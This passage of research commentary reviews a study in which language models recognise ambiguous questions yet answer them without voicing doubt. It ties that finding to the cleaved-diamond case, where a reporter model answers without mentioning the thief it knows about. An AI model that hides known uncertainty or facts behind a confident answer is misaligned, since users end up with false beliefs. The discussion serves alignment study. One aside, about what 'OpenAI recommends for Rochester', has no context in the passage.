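
Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models often recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. But when asked to answer the questions, the models typically did so more than 95% of the time and almost never refused. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

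Su and Cardie suggest that models learn to hide their doubts because training rewards answers that people rate as helpful. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The low figures may also partly reflect the instruction to answer directly. And the study sorted responses only into answers, refusals and clarifying questions, so it can't distinguish a silent guess about which *Annie* the user meant from an answer that states its assumption, which is what OpenAI recommends for Rochester.

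The models' judgments also suggest that false flags could be a problem. Many models called clear questions ambiguous, so they would have flagged a lot of clear questions if they had flagged every one they considered ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite problem, classifying about 90% of the clear questions correctly but recognising only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones.

Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them even less likely to ask for clarification. The passages helped them recognise clear questions but not ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie think the passages mainly acted as a cue that a question was answerable. The same tendency would be a problem in a reporter with access to all the predictor's information, because in the cleaved diamond case, even complete information doesn't determine an answer.

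These results come from old models, including GPT-4.1, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026. The questions were also underspecified rather than indeterminate, since a user who asks about *Annie* can usually say which version they mean.

Asking more clarifying questions isn't always better. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares people with language models and finds that people rarely ask directly about ambiguous wording. The wording often seems to have been left vague for brevity, and spelling it out wouldn't have helped with the task. Models do sometimes ask, for instance, what "the previous one" refers to. It would be better to measure how often users end up with false beliefs than how many questions a model asks. By that measure, a model that assumes the 1982 *Annie* and says so does fine, while a reporter that answers "yes" about the cleaved diamond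 without mentioning the thief does badly.
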